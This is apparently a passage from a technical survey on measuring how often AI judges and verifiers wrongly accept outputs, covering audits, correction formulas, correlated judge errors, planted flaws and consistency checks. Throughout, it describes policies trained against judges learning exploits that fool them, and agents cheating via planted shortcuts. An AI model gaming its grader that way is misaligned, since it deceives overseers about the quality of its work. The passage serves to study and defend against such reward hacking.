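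The blind spot may have come from the reasoning judges' training, in which they first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped this stage and trained judges only on the gold judge's scores, policies still exploited those judges, but the gold judge gave the policies low scores. Skipping the stage hardly changed the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect). A reference is therefore a poor check on a grader that learned from its reasoning, and an ordinary agreement test may not reveal the problem.

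Adding judges to a panel helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones, because their mistakes tend to overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues count a verifier's acceptance as wrong only if all three panel members reject the criterion, so an exploit goes uncounted if even one member makes the same mistake as the verifier. One of the three, GPT-5.4, comes from the same developer as both verifiers.

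The researchers compared the panel's judgments with those of human experts and found macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81. The strong verifier scored 80, so this test gives no reason to consider the panel more accurate. The answers came from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against either verifier, so the test could not show whether the panel recognises the exploits that such training produces.

The rubric can also hide mistakes. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%, and rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Most of these faults wouldn't count as mistakes in a detection rate based on the rubric.

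Similar doubts apply to studies of how often models cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reported cheating rates from 21% to 76% for seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decided which runs counted as cheating, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents. The researchers validated their judges, but a model may be especially likely to overlook tricks it would use itself.

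Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting a flaw in the grader, as Wang and colleagues did in the CHERRL testbed. They then know which feature earns an undeserved reward and don't need another judge to find it. This only works for the planted flaw, and the policy may also exploit flaws that nobody knows about.

### Which outputs to label

More detailed training logs can't replace outside labels. Moya and colleagues prove this for a verifier that accepts every right answer. If every accepted answer in a training run is right, the run leaves the same records as it would if some of those answers were wrong, because the verifier would give the same rewards and the policy would go through the same updates. A monitor that sees only those records, and knows nothing else about which answers are right, would therefore raise alarms equally often in both cases.

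Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs. Because detection can change quickly during training, researchers need labels from several checkpoints, preferably for the same held-out prompts. Egashira and colleagues saw the false positive rate approach 1 within 50 steps, whereas the policies that deceived Liu and colleagues' gold judge improved slowly until step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. A single audit at step 500 would have missed both changes as they happened, because it would have come after the rise in the false positive rate and before the policies' faster improvement.

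It also helps to count distinct exploits, not just outputs. Suppose 450 of 500 wrong outputs use one exploit that the grader always misses, and the other 50 use ten exploits that it always catches. The detection rate is 10% by output but 91% (10 of 11) by exploit. The rate by output measures how badly the grader is doing with the current policy, but counting by exploit shows that one repair might fix most of the problem. The 450 outputs are also much weaker evidence than 450 unrelated mistakes would be, since they all test the same flaw. Such repetition is common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 88% of the wrong answers that a judge accepted were empty.

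Finally, researchers have to label some of the outputs that the grader rejects, because labels for the accepted outputs alone give the false-acceptance mass but not the detection rate. After training in the first example, the grader accepted 82 answers, 10 of them wrong, and rejected 18. Without labels for the rejected answers, the detection rate could be anything from 0%, if all 18 were right, to 18/28, or 64%, if all were wrong. In fact, 10 were wrong and 8 were right, so the detection rate was 10/20, or 50%. From the same labels, researchers would also learn that the grader was rejecting a tenth of the policy's right answers.

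## Estimating the error rate from a small random audit

A judge can grade an output in seconds, while an expert may need an hour to check it. Suppose a developer has a judge's verdicts on 10,000 outputs from a trained policy but can get gold labels for only 300. The developer could estimate the judge's error rates from a labelled set and use them to correct the verdicts, or label a random sample of the trained policy's own outputs and use the verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. Reusing one labelled set to correct the verdicts on many policies can cause large errors, although it requires less labelling.

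### Correcting a judge's acceptance rate

Let p be the share of outputs that the judge accepts and θ the share that are right. Let s be the judge's sensitivity (the share of right outputs it accepts) and t its specificity (the share of wrong outputs it rejects). Every accepted output is either right or a wrong one that the judge missed, so

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t) = θ(s + t − 1) + 1 − t
θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

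The second line is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the confusion matrix from the background section, the judge accepted 58% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75. The correction gives 0.33/0.55 = 0.60, the true share of correct answers. The false-acceptance mass is then (1 − θ)(1 − t) = 0.10.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for AI judges. It shows that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 overstates the success rate when fewer than 75% of outputs are right and understates it when more are. In the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while intervals based on the correction did so about 95% of the time.

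The corrected estimate is only as precise as the estimates of s and t. If the judge has graded a very large number of outputs, the variance of the estimate is about

[(1 − θ)² · t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the labelled set. The quantity s + t − 1 is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Because the formula divides by its square, a weak judge makes the estimate very uncertain.

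For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a policy that is right half the time, the 95% interval for the policy's accuracy is about ±9 percentage points with 100 outputs labelled correct and 100 labelled incorrect. If the developer ignored the judge and labelled 200 of the policy's outputs, the interval would be ±7 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than estimating the success rate directly from the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

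### Error rates from another policy

The correction still works if a new policy is right more or less often, as long as s and t stay the same. The weaker policy in the background section was right 20% of the time, and the same judge accepted 36% of its answers. The correction gives (0.36 + 0.75 − 1)/0.55 = 0.20, which matches the policy's true accuracy. The estimator that Lee and colleagues describe as unbiased under distribution shift is unbiased only when the shift leaves s and t unchanged.

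Training against a judge usually lowers its specificity because, as the previous section explained, training removes the mistakes that the judge catches. Suppose a developer measures a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on the starting policy's outputs. After training, half of the outputs are right and the sensitivity is still 0.9, but the specificity has fallen to 0.6.

| | True value | Estimate with the old error rates |
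|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs the judge accepts | 0.65 | – |
| Share of right outputs | 0.50 | (0.65 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.69 |
| False-acceptance mass | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

The corrected success rate is further from the true success rate than the raw acceptance rate is, and the developer would underestimate the false-acceptance mass by a factor of more than six.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the size of this error, which they call transport bias. If s₀ and t₀ are the error rates from the labelled set and s and t are the judge's rates on the new policy's outputs, then with enough data the estimate is too high by

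[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.19. A fall in specificity makes a policy look better than it is, and a fall in sensitivity makes it look worse. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not always help, because if the judge is right about a particular output 40% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts is right only 35% of the time.

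Sensitivity can also fall. AgentRewardBench is a public set of expert-labelled recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on websites. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of it in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts but only 18–48% among the longest. They didn't rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show length alone caused the fall. If the pattern is real, a judge calibrated on short attempts would underrate an agent whose successful attempts are long.

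In their own partly synthetic benchmark with four agents, the correction had a bias of up to 0.245, even though it used the exact error rates for the calibration data. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With random audits of each agent's own outputs, the bias stayed below 0.003 and the intervals contained the true value about 94–95% of the time. The benchmark is strong evidence about the statistics, but it did not use live AI judges.

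Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real judges. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Here are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels for everything | 4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
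| Correction with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

PPI++ is a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the average of the gold labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts. Of these methods, only PPI++ identified the better model, but it overestimated that model's lead. The judge's Youden index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from Gemma's wrong ones.

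Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index and the difference between models as warning signs. A small difference does not prove safety. On maths questions, for example, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in the index included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Another possible remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of output, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error of the corrected success rate was 0.077. Randomly auditing 12% of the target agent's attempts reduced this error to about 0.02.

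### Random audits with known probabilities

An audit avoids transport bias because its labels come from the policy under test. For each output, the auditor fixes a probability of checking it and then lets a random draw decide. The augmented estimator combines the labels with the judge's scores:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ) · (Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

Here mᵢ is the predicted probability that output i is right, based on the judge's score, and φᵢ is the probability that the auditor checks it. Rᵢ is 1 if the auditor checks the output and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is the gold label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Dividing by φᵢ lets each checked output also represent similar unchecked ones. For example, if the auditor checks half the outputs, each correction counts twice.

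Here is an audit of six outputs:

| Output | Predicted probability of being right | Probability of a check | Result of the check | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Right | 0.9 + 0.1/0.5 = 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Not checked | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.8 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | Right | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | Wrong | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Not checked | 0.1 |

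The contributions add up to 2.3, so the estimated success rate is 2.3/6 = 0.38. The judge's scores alone would give 0.62. If output 2 is right and output 6 is wrong, the true rate is 0.50. The audit had 16 equally likely outcomes, with estimates ranging from 0.32 to 0.68 and averaging exactly 0.50. Most of the spread comes from output 3, where the judge was confident and wrong. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

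This guarantee requires independent random draws with probabilities set before the audit, correct gold labels, and predictions that don't use the output's own label. It fails if the auditor skips outputs that take too long to check, because those outputs then have zero probability of being checked.

The same formula estimates the false-acceptance mass if Y is 1 for outputs that are both wrong and accepted, and m is the predicted probability that Y is 1. Rejected outputs then contribute zero, so only accepted outputs need checking.

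In theory, the most efficient audit checks each output with a probability proportional to √[m(1 − m)], where m is the output's predicted probability, subject to a minimum. It checks an output with a predicted probability of 0.5 about five times as often as one with 0.99. But a policy that has learned to exploit the judge writes wrong outputs that the judge is confident about, which this rule checks least. An exploit that the auditor had a 1% chance of checking would count as 100 outputs, so finding one could change the estimate greatly. Uniform checking loses little efficiency. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, its variance was 7.7% above the theoretical optimum.

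They recommend a random audit as the default whenever there is money for human labels, and label-free estimates from several judges only as a secondary check.

### How many labels a judge can save

The judge's scores make an audit more precise, but there is a limit to how much they can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many extra gold labels a judge's verdicts are worth. With uniform random sampling and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased estimator can multiply the effective number of gold labels by more than

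1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the gold labels, which here equals the Matthews correlation coefficient. For the judge in the background section, ρ is 0.55, so the largest possible factor is 1.42. Even with unlimited free verdicts, 100 gold labels are worth at most 142.

Their main theorem limits the factor to at most 2 if the judge agrees with the gold label at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge is no more accurate than one that accepts every answer, but even a good judge can meet this condition when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and the judge rejects all five wrong answers but also five right ones. The judge agrees with the gold label 95% of the time, yet ρ² is 0.47 and the largest possible factor is 1.9.

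Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons between chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little.

The limit for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs may also help, although it rarely gave more than a twofold saving in the paper's experiments.

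Exploitation reduces the number of labels the judge saves. If a policy has learned to get nearly every wrong answer accepted, the verdicts hardly differ between right and wrong answers, so ρ is close to zero and the judge saves almost none.

### Putting limits on the judge's errors

A slightly biased estimator can beat the limit for unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the policy's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. They keep each error rate within a range calculated from the labelled outputs, which prevents implausible values when labels are scarce. The range narrows as more outputs are labelled.

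On two public datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%, roughly the benefit of 40% more labels. The gains were largest with few labels.

Their theory covers the simpler case in which each error rate is a single fixed value. If those values are wrong, having the judge grade more outputs won't remove the resulting bias. When failures are rare, errors in the rate at which the judge rejects correct outputs matter most. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a small error in that rate shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in the rate at which the judge catches wrong outputs. Using limits on these rates from an earlier policy would therefore bring back the transport problem, so the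 labels should come from the current policy's outputs.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that threshold into a rejection rate for the judge and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and the judge rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If exactly 10% of outputs were wrong, the judge would reject 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of all outputs. With 10,000 verdicts and the judge's error rates estimated from 20 wrong and 180 right outputs, the margin is about 2.7 points, so the policy passes if the judge rejects fewer than 10.8% of its outputs.

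In the experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually recognised acceptable models more often than this test did. This test's advantage is that it shows how the result depends on the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation behind the margin may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact methods for that case.

### Checking accepted outputs for rare exploits

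Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds no errors. If a share x of accepted outputs were wrong, this would happen with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for x gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 checks with no errors, the bound is 0.99%. One error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

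The 1% is a share of accepted outputs, and the false-positive rate can be much higher. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of all outputs and 1% of those are wrong, so the false-acceptance mass is 0.9%. If half of the rejected outputs are wrong, then 5.9% of all outputs are wrong, and the false-positive rate is 0.9/5.9, or about 15%.

A clean audit of the starting policy doesn't show that training will be safe. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, exploits that the grader accepted made up only about 1% of the starting policy's outputs, but they became established within 300 training steps.

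The 300 outputs should also come from different prompts. Suppose an auditor checks ten outputs for each of 30 prompts, and an exploit works either on every output to a prompt or on none. The audit then contains only 30 independent checks, and the bound is 9.5%. Ameur and colleagues simulated a related mistake with eight equally good systems and ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating tasks from the same repository as independent led to a false claim of a difference in 18.8% of cases, and grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

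Auditors can check a larger share of suspicious outputs as long as they record each output's chance of being checked. Suppose a filter marks 200 of 10,000 accepted outputs as unusual. The auditor checks all 200 and finds 40 exploits, then checks 300 random outputs from the other 9,800 and finds none. The estimated share of exploits is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%. Dividing 40 by the 500 checks would have given a misleading 8%. The developer can now fix the exploits found in the marked outputs, but nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unmarked ones.

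### Looking more than once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the auditor chooses the sample size in advance and calculates the interval once. Auditors often recalculate it as labels arrive and stop once it looks good enough. Each recalculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate, and stopping when the result looks good makes the final interval more likely to be a miss. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after each of up to 3,000 attempts. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits.

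A confidence sequence gives an interval at each look at the data, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true error rate. To construct one, Ameur and colleagues imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money against each possible error rate and bets that the true rate is different. If the possible rate is correct, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore discard any rate against which the gambler has reached 20 units, and the remaining rates form the interval.

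For example, suppose the proposed error rate is 10% and a single bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.45 after each wrong output and by 0.95 after each right one. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1. If 12 of the first 30 outputs are wrong, the gambler has 1.45¹² × 0.95¹⁸, or about 34 units, so the auditor can reject the proposed 10% rate. The full method averages bets of several sizes in both directions and uses the augmented estimator's corrections for unchecked outputs.

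In the simulation, the confidence sequence contained the true error rate at every look in 99.5% of the audits. It also lets the auditor change the probability of a check based on earlier results, but its intervals are wider than an ordinary interval computed from the same labels.

One sequence cannot cover a whole training run, because it assumes a fixed error rate and each update changes the policy. Each checkpoint needs its own audit. With ten checkpoints and a separate 95% guarantee for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true error rate could be as high as 40% if the audits are independent. Giving each checkpoint a 99.5% guarantee keeps that chance at or below 5%. To show that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, an auditor then needs about 530 clean checks per checkpoint, compared with 300 for a 95% guarantee.

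## Estimating the error rate when nobody can label the outputs

An audit needs someone who can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and there may be no such person for a long research proof or a forecast about the next decade. Developers can still measure how often several judges agree, plant flaws in outputs, search for contradictory verdicts, or test the judge on similar tasks with known answers. Each approach replaces the missing labels with an assumption that training against the judge can make false.

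### Error rates from agreement alone

Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate judges' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They used a latent-class model, which treats whether each output is right as a hidden category and finds the error rates that best explain the judges' verdicts. The model assumes that the judges are conditionally independent, which means that among right outputs, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same is true among wrong outputs. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from the judges responding to whether the output is right, so the amount of agreement shows how accurate they are.

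Three judges are enough. Suppose judges A, B and C grade the same large set of outputs:

| Judges | Outputs that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| A | 58% |
| B | 66% |
| C | 65% |
| A and B | 46.2% |
| A and C | 44.3% |
| B and C | 50.1% |
| A, B and C | 37.77% |

These seven numbers have to determine seven unknowns: the share of correct outputs θ, and the sensitivity s and specificity t of each of the three judges. Two judges would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

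If the verdicts of A and B were unrelated, both judges would accept 0.58 × 0.66 = 38.28% of the outputs. They both accept 46.2%, and the difference of 0.0792 is their covariance, c_AB. Ameur and colleagues give the equations for three conditionally independent judges, where J = s + t − 1 is a judge's Youden index:

c_AB = θ(1 − θ) · J_A · J_B
T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) · J_A · J_B · J_C

The first equation has the same form for the other two pairs, whose covariances are 0.066 for A and C and 0.072 for B and C. To calculate T, subtract each judge's acceptance rate from its verdict (1 or 0), multiply the three differences for each output, and average over all outputs. Here T is −0.00792. The solution takes four steps:

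1. Calculate T² / (c_AB · c_AC · c_BC) = 0.167. The Youden indices cancel, and some algebra gives θ(1 − θ) = 1/(0.167 + 4) = 0.24.
2. This makes θ either 0.4 or 0.6. Because T is negative, 1 − 2θ must be negative too, so θ is 0.6.
3. J_A² = c_AB · c_AC / (0.24 · c_BC) = 0.3025, so J_A is 0.55.
4. A's specificity is 1 − 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.75, and its sensitivity is 0.55 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.80.

Judge A is the grader from the confusion matrix in the background section. The calculation recovers both of its error rates, and therefore its false-acceptance mass of 0.10, without using any labels.

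Steps 2 and 3 also assume that every judge is better than chance. The verdicts are equally consistent with 40% of the outputs being right and all three judges tending to reject right outputs and accept wrong ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of how reliable individual verdicts are, chooses the explanation that agrees with the majority vote. That explanation would be wrong if a policy had learned to write wrong answers that most judges find more convincing than right ones.

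Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough to estimate error rates without labels if they grade two groups with different shares of correct cases. For example, two judges could grade a weak policy and a strong one, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. But each judge must have the same error rates on both policies, the assumption that causes transport bias.

### When the judges share mistakes

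Suppose the policy has now trained against judge A. As before, 60% of its answers are right, but 20% contain ordinary mistakes and 20% are exploits that look exactly like right answers to all three judges. Each judge accepts exploits as often as it accepts right answers, so the latent-class model counts both as right:

| | Latent-class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 60% |
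| Judge A's false-positive rate | 25% | 52.5% |
| Judge A's false-acceptance mass | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The wrong estimates fit the verdicts perfectly, so no statistical test on the verdicts could reveal the problem.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, their verdicts are compatible with any share of correct outputs from 0% to 100%. This is because, whatever the share, the verdicts might be unrelated to whether the outputs are correct. Adding more judges doesn't help, and neither does assuming that correct outputs get at least as many votes on average as wrong ones, because the two averages could be equal.

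Outside information about a judge's accuracy narrows the range. If a judge accepts a share p of the outputs, and we know that it accepts at least a share a of right outputs and rejects at least a share b of wrong ones, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

Judge A accepts 69% of the trained policy's answers. If we know only that it accepts at least 75% of right answers and rejects at least 40% of wrong ones, the share of right answers is between 22.5% and 92%. This range is valid however much the judges' mistakes overlap, but it is too wide to be very useful. The limits of 75% and 40% also have to come from labels on other tasks.

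AI judges share many mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much more often models choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was only slightly stronger on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause.

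Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, summarise a panel by its effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A panel made from five small open models, each with two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21, so its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, each choosing the better answer in 91–93% of pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

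Combining strong and weak models in a panel of eleven increased the effective number to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. A panel that is better for estimating error rates can therefore be slightly worse at grading.

Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority view of 100 people as the gold label. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%. Established ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered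 at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared mistakes. Some of the items are ambiguous even to people, which may have lowered the judges' accuracy.

Asking one judge several times makes the problem worse. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per answer from seven open models, under different prompts and on two sets of problems. On the easier set, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent-class model that treated the verdicts as independent underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and problem set, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the true value. The latent-class model counts matching verdicts as evidence that the judge is accurate, even when the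 judge has made the same mistake ten times.

Zhang and Martinez reduced the typical error of the estimates to 0.13 by adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. Ameur and colleagues instead suggest setting an upper limit on how much the judges' errors depend on each other, and using it to calculate a range of possible success rates. In one of their simulations, the true success rate was 0.525, the three-judge formula gave 0.502, and the range was 0.413 to 0.597. But the limit also has to come from another source, such as human labels.

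These corrections address mistakes that judges happen to share, but training a policy against one judge can produce many more shared mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained policies against a judge that had no reference answers, and reported that judges from other families and of other sizes had the same blind spot. Liu and colleagues found that a policy trained against one judge could also deceive stronger ones.

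The overlap between judges' errors isn't always large. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges and showed them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge that had played no part in training. Answers from runs against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled it. Answers from runs against the two stronger Qwen judges fooled it 7% to 36% of the time, although some of those answers were correct and the grading program had misread them. A judge kept out of training can reveal many exploits because its acceptance rate doesn't rise with the training judge's. But the latent-class model counts exploits that fool both judges as right answers.

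### Planted flaws

A developer can also take some of the policy's outputs, change each one so that it is wrong, and count how many the judge rejects. Nobody needs to know whether the original output was right, because changing the final number in a calculation, for example, almost certainly gives a wrong answer either way. If the judge rejects 150 of 200 altered outputs, its specificity on those planted flaws is 75%.

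Planting mistakes doesn't reveal the judge's sensitivity, because the unchanged outputs still have no labels. But sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so we can calculate an upper limit on the false-acceptance mass. Judge A accepts 69% of the trained policy's answers. If its specificity is 75%, at least (0.69 − 0.25)/0.75 = 58.7% of the answers must be right, and the false-acceptance mass is at most 0.413 × 0.25 = 0.10. The true value is 0.21. The limit is wrong because it assumes that the judge catches the policy's own mistakes as often as the planted ones, and the judge catches the exploits far less often.

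In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code written by a language model, and used these bugs to train and test models that criticise code. They also used bugs that the language model had made itself and that people had found. These are more realistic, but the set excludes every bug that nobody noticed.

Planted flaws may be easier to catch than a policy's own for two reasons. First, an edit often contradicts the text around it. If someone changes 28 to 38 in the middle of a solution, the following lines still use 28, and the judge can notice the mismatch without understanding the problem. A strong policy that makes an early mistake usually reasons consistently from it. Second, training reinforces the mistakes that the judge accepts, while a person planting flaws has no such feedback. The probe that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested,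 for example, detected deliberately flawed programs far better than the trained policy's own wrong ones.

Wang included a similar test among his predictors, measuring how well each judge detected a wrong last step in a solution. Across eight combinations of policy and judge, this measure correlated at 0.57 with the depth of later exploitation, compared with 0.76 for the judge's AUC on the policy's own answers. Eight combinations are too few to establish that the AUC is the better predictor, but the planted mistakes predicted exploitation only imprecisely, even though one of the exploits his policy learned was of the same kind, a correct solution with a wrong last sum.

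Planted flaws can also exaggerate the danger if the policy almost never writes them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a policy with no junk in its fine-tuning data wrote only five junk answers in 76,800 samples while training against the most vulnerable judge.

To make the test harder, developers can train another model to plant flaws that the judge misses, like the sneaky prover described earlier. The labels remain reliable if this model is only allowed to make changes that are certain to introduce an error, but this restriction rules out many of the subtle mistakes a policy could learn to make.

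### Contradictory verdicts

If a judge accepts two answers that can't both be right, it has made at least one mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checks of this kind for tasks where nobody can verify a model's answers. For example, a model that gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening must have at least one probability wrong. Goel and colleagues recommend consistency checks for AI judges too.

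Training with GRPO makes one such check easy, because the policy already writes several answers to each problem. Suppose the judge accepts six of eight answers, and the six accepted answers have final results 41, 41, 41, 31, 31 and 36. Only one result can be right, so at least three acceptances are mistakes. In general, the number of false acceptances for a problem is at least the number of accepted answers minus the size of the largest group of accepted answers with the same result. Summing this bound over problems and dividing by the total number of answers, accepted or not, gives a lower bound on the false-acceptance mass without any labels.

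The check doesn't show which acceptances are wrong. If the right result is 41, three of the six are wrong. If it is 31, four are wrong, and if it is 36, five are. If the right result is none of these numbers, all six are wrong.

Counting contradictions gives only a lower bound on the judge's error rate, because wrong verdicts don't have to contradict each other. If all eight answers end in 31 and the judge accepts them all, the check finds no mistakes, even if 31 is wrong. Training makes this more likely when it makes the policy's samples more alike, as it did in the runs Wang checked. The number of contradictions can therefore fall during training while the judge accepts more wrong answers.

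A judge can be very consistent and still almost useless. The smallest judge that Zhang and Martinez tested accepted 79% of the wrong answers on the easier problems and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Its ten verdicts on the same answer were so similar that they provided only as much information as 1.1 independent verdicts. A judge that accepts everything would pass any test that repeats or rephrases a question, but it would fail a test with incompatible answers because it would accept them all. Developers should therefore choose tests in which the likely mistakes would produce contradictions. If they train a judge to avoid contradictions, they should then test it with new tests, because it might have learned to be consistent without becoming more accurate.

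### Hidden answers

Developers can mix in some tasks whose answers they know, hide those answers from both the judge and the policy's training, and measure the judge's error rate on those tasks. This is a random audit of a different set of tasks, so its result applies to the tasks without answers only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both sets.

Hidden answers reveal exploitation very well on the tasks they cover. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained policies with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems against judges that never saw the answers. After one round, the original judges' false-positive rates rose from 65% to 89%, from 44% to 93% and from 60% to 89%. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the judge's pass rate on the full test set rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When training rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy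 rose by 3 points and the judge did not become noticeably more lenient.

Hidden answers can also correct a judge's ranking of models. Goel and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a much larger Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small model was right 41% of the time and the large one 51%. The judge seems to have favoured the model whose mistakes were more like its own. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

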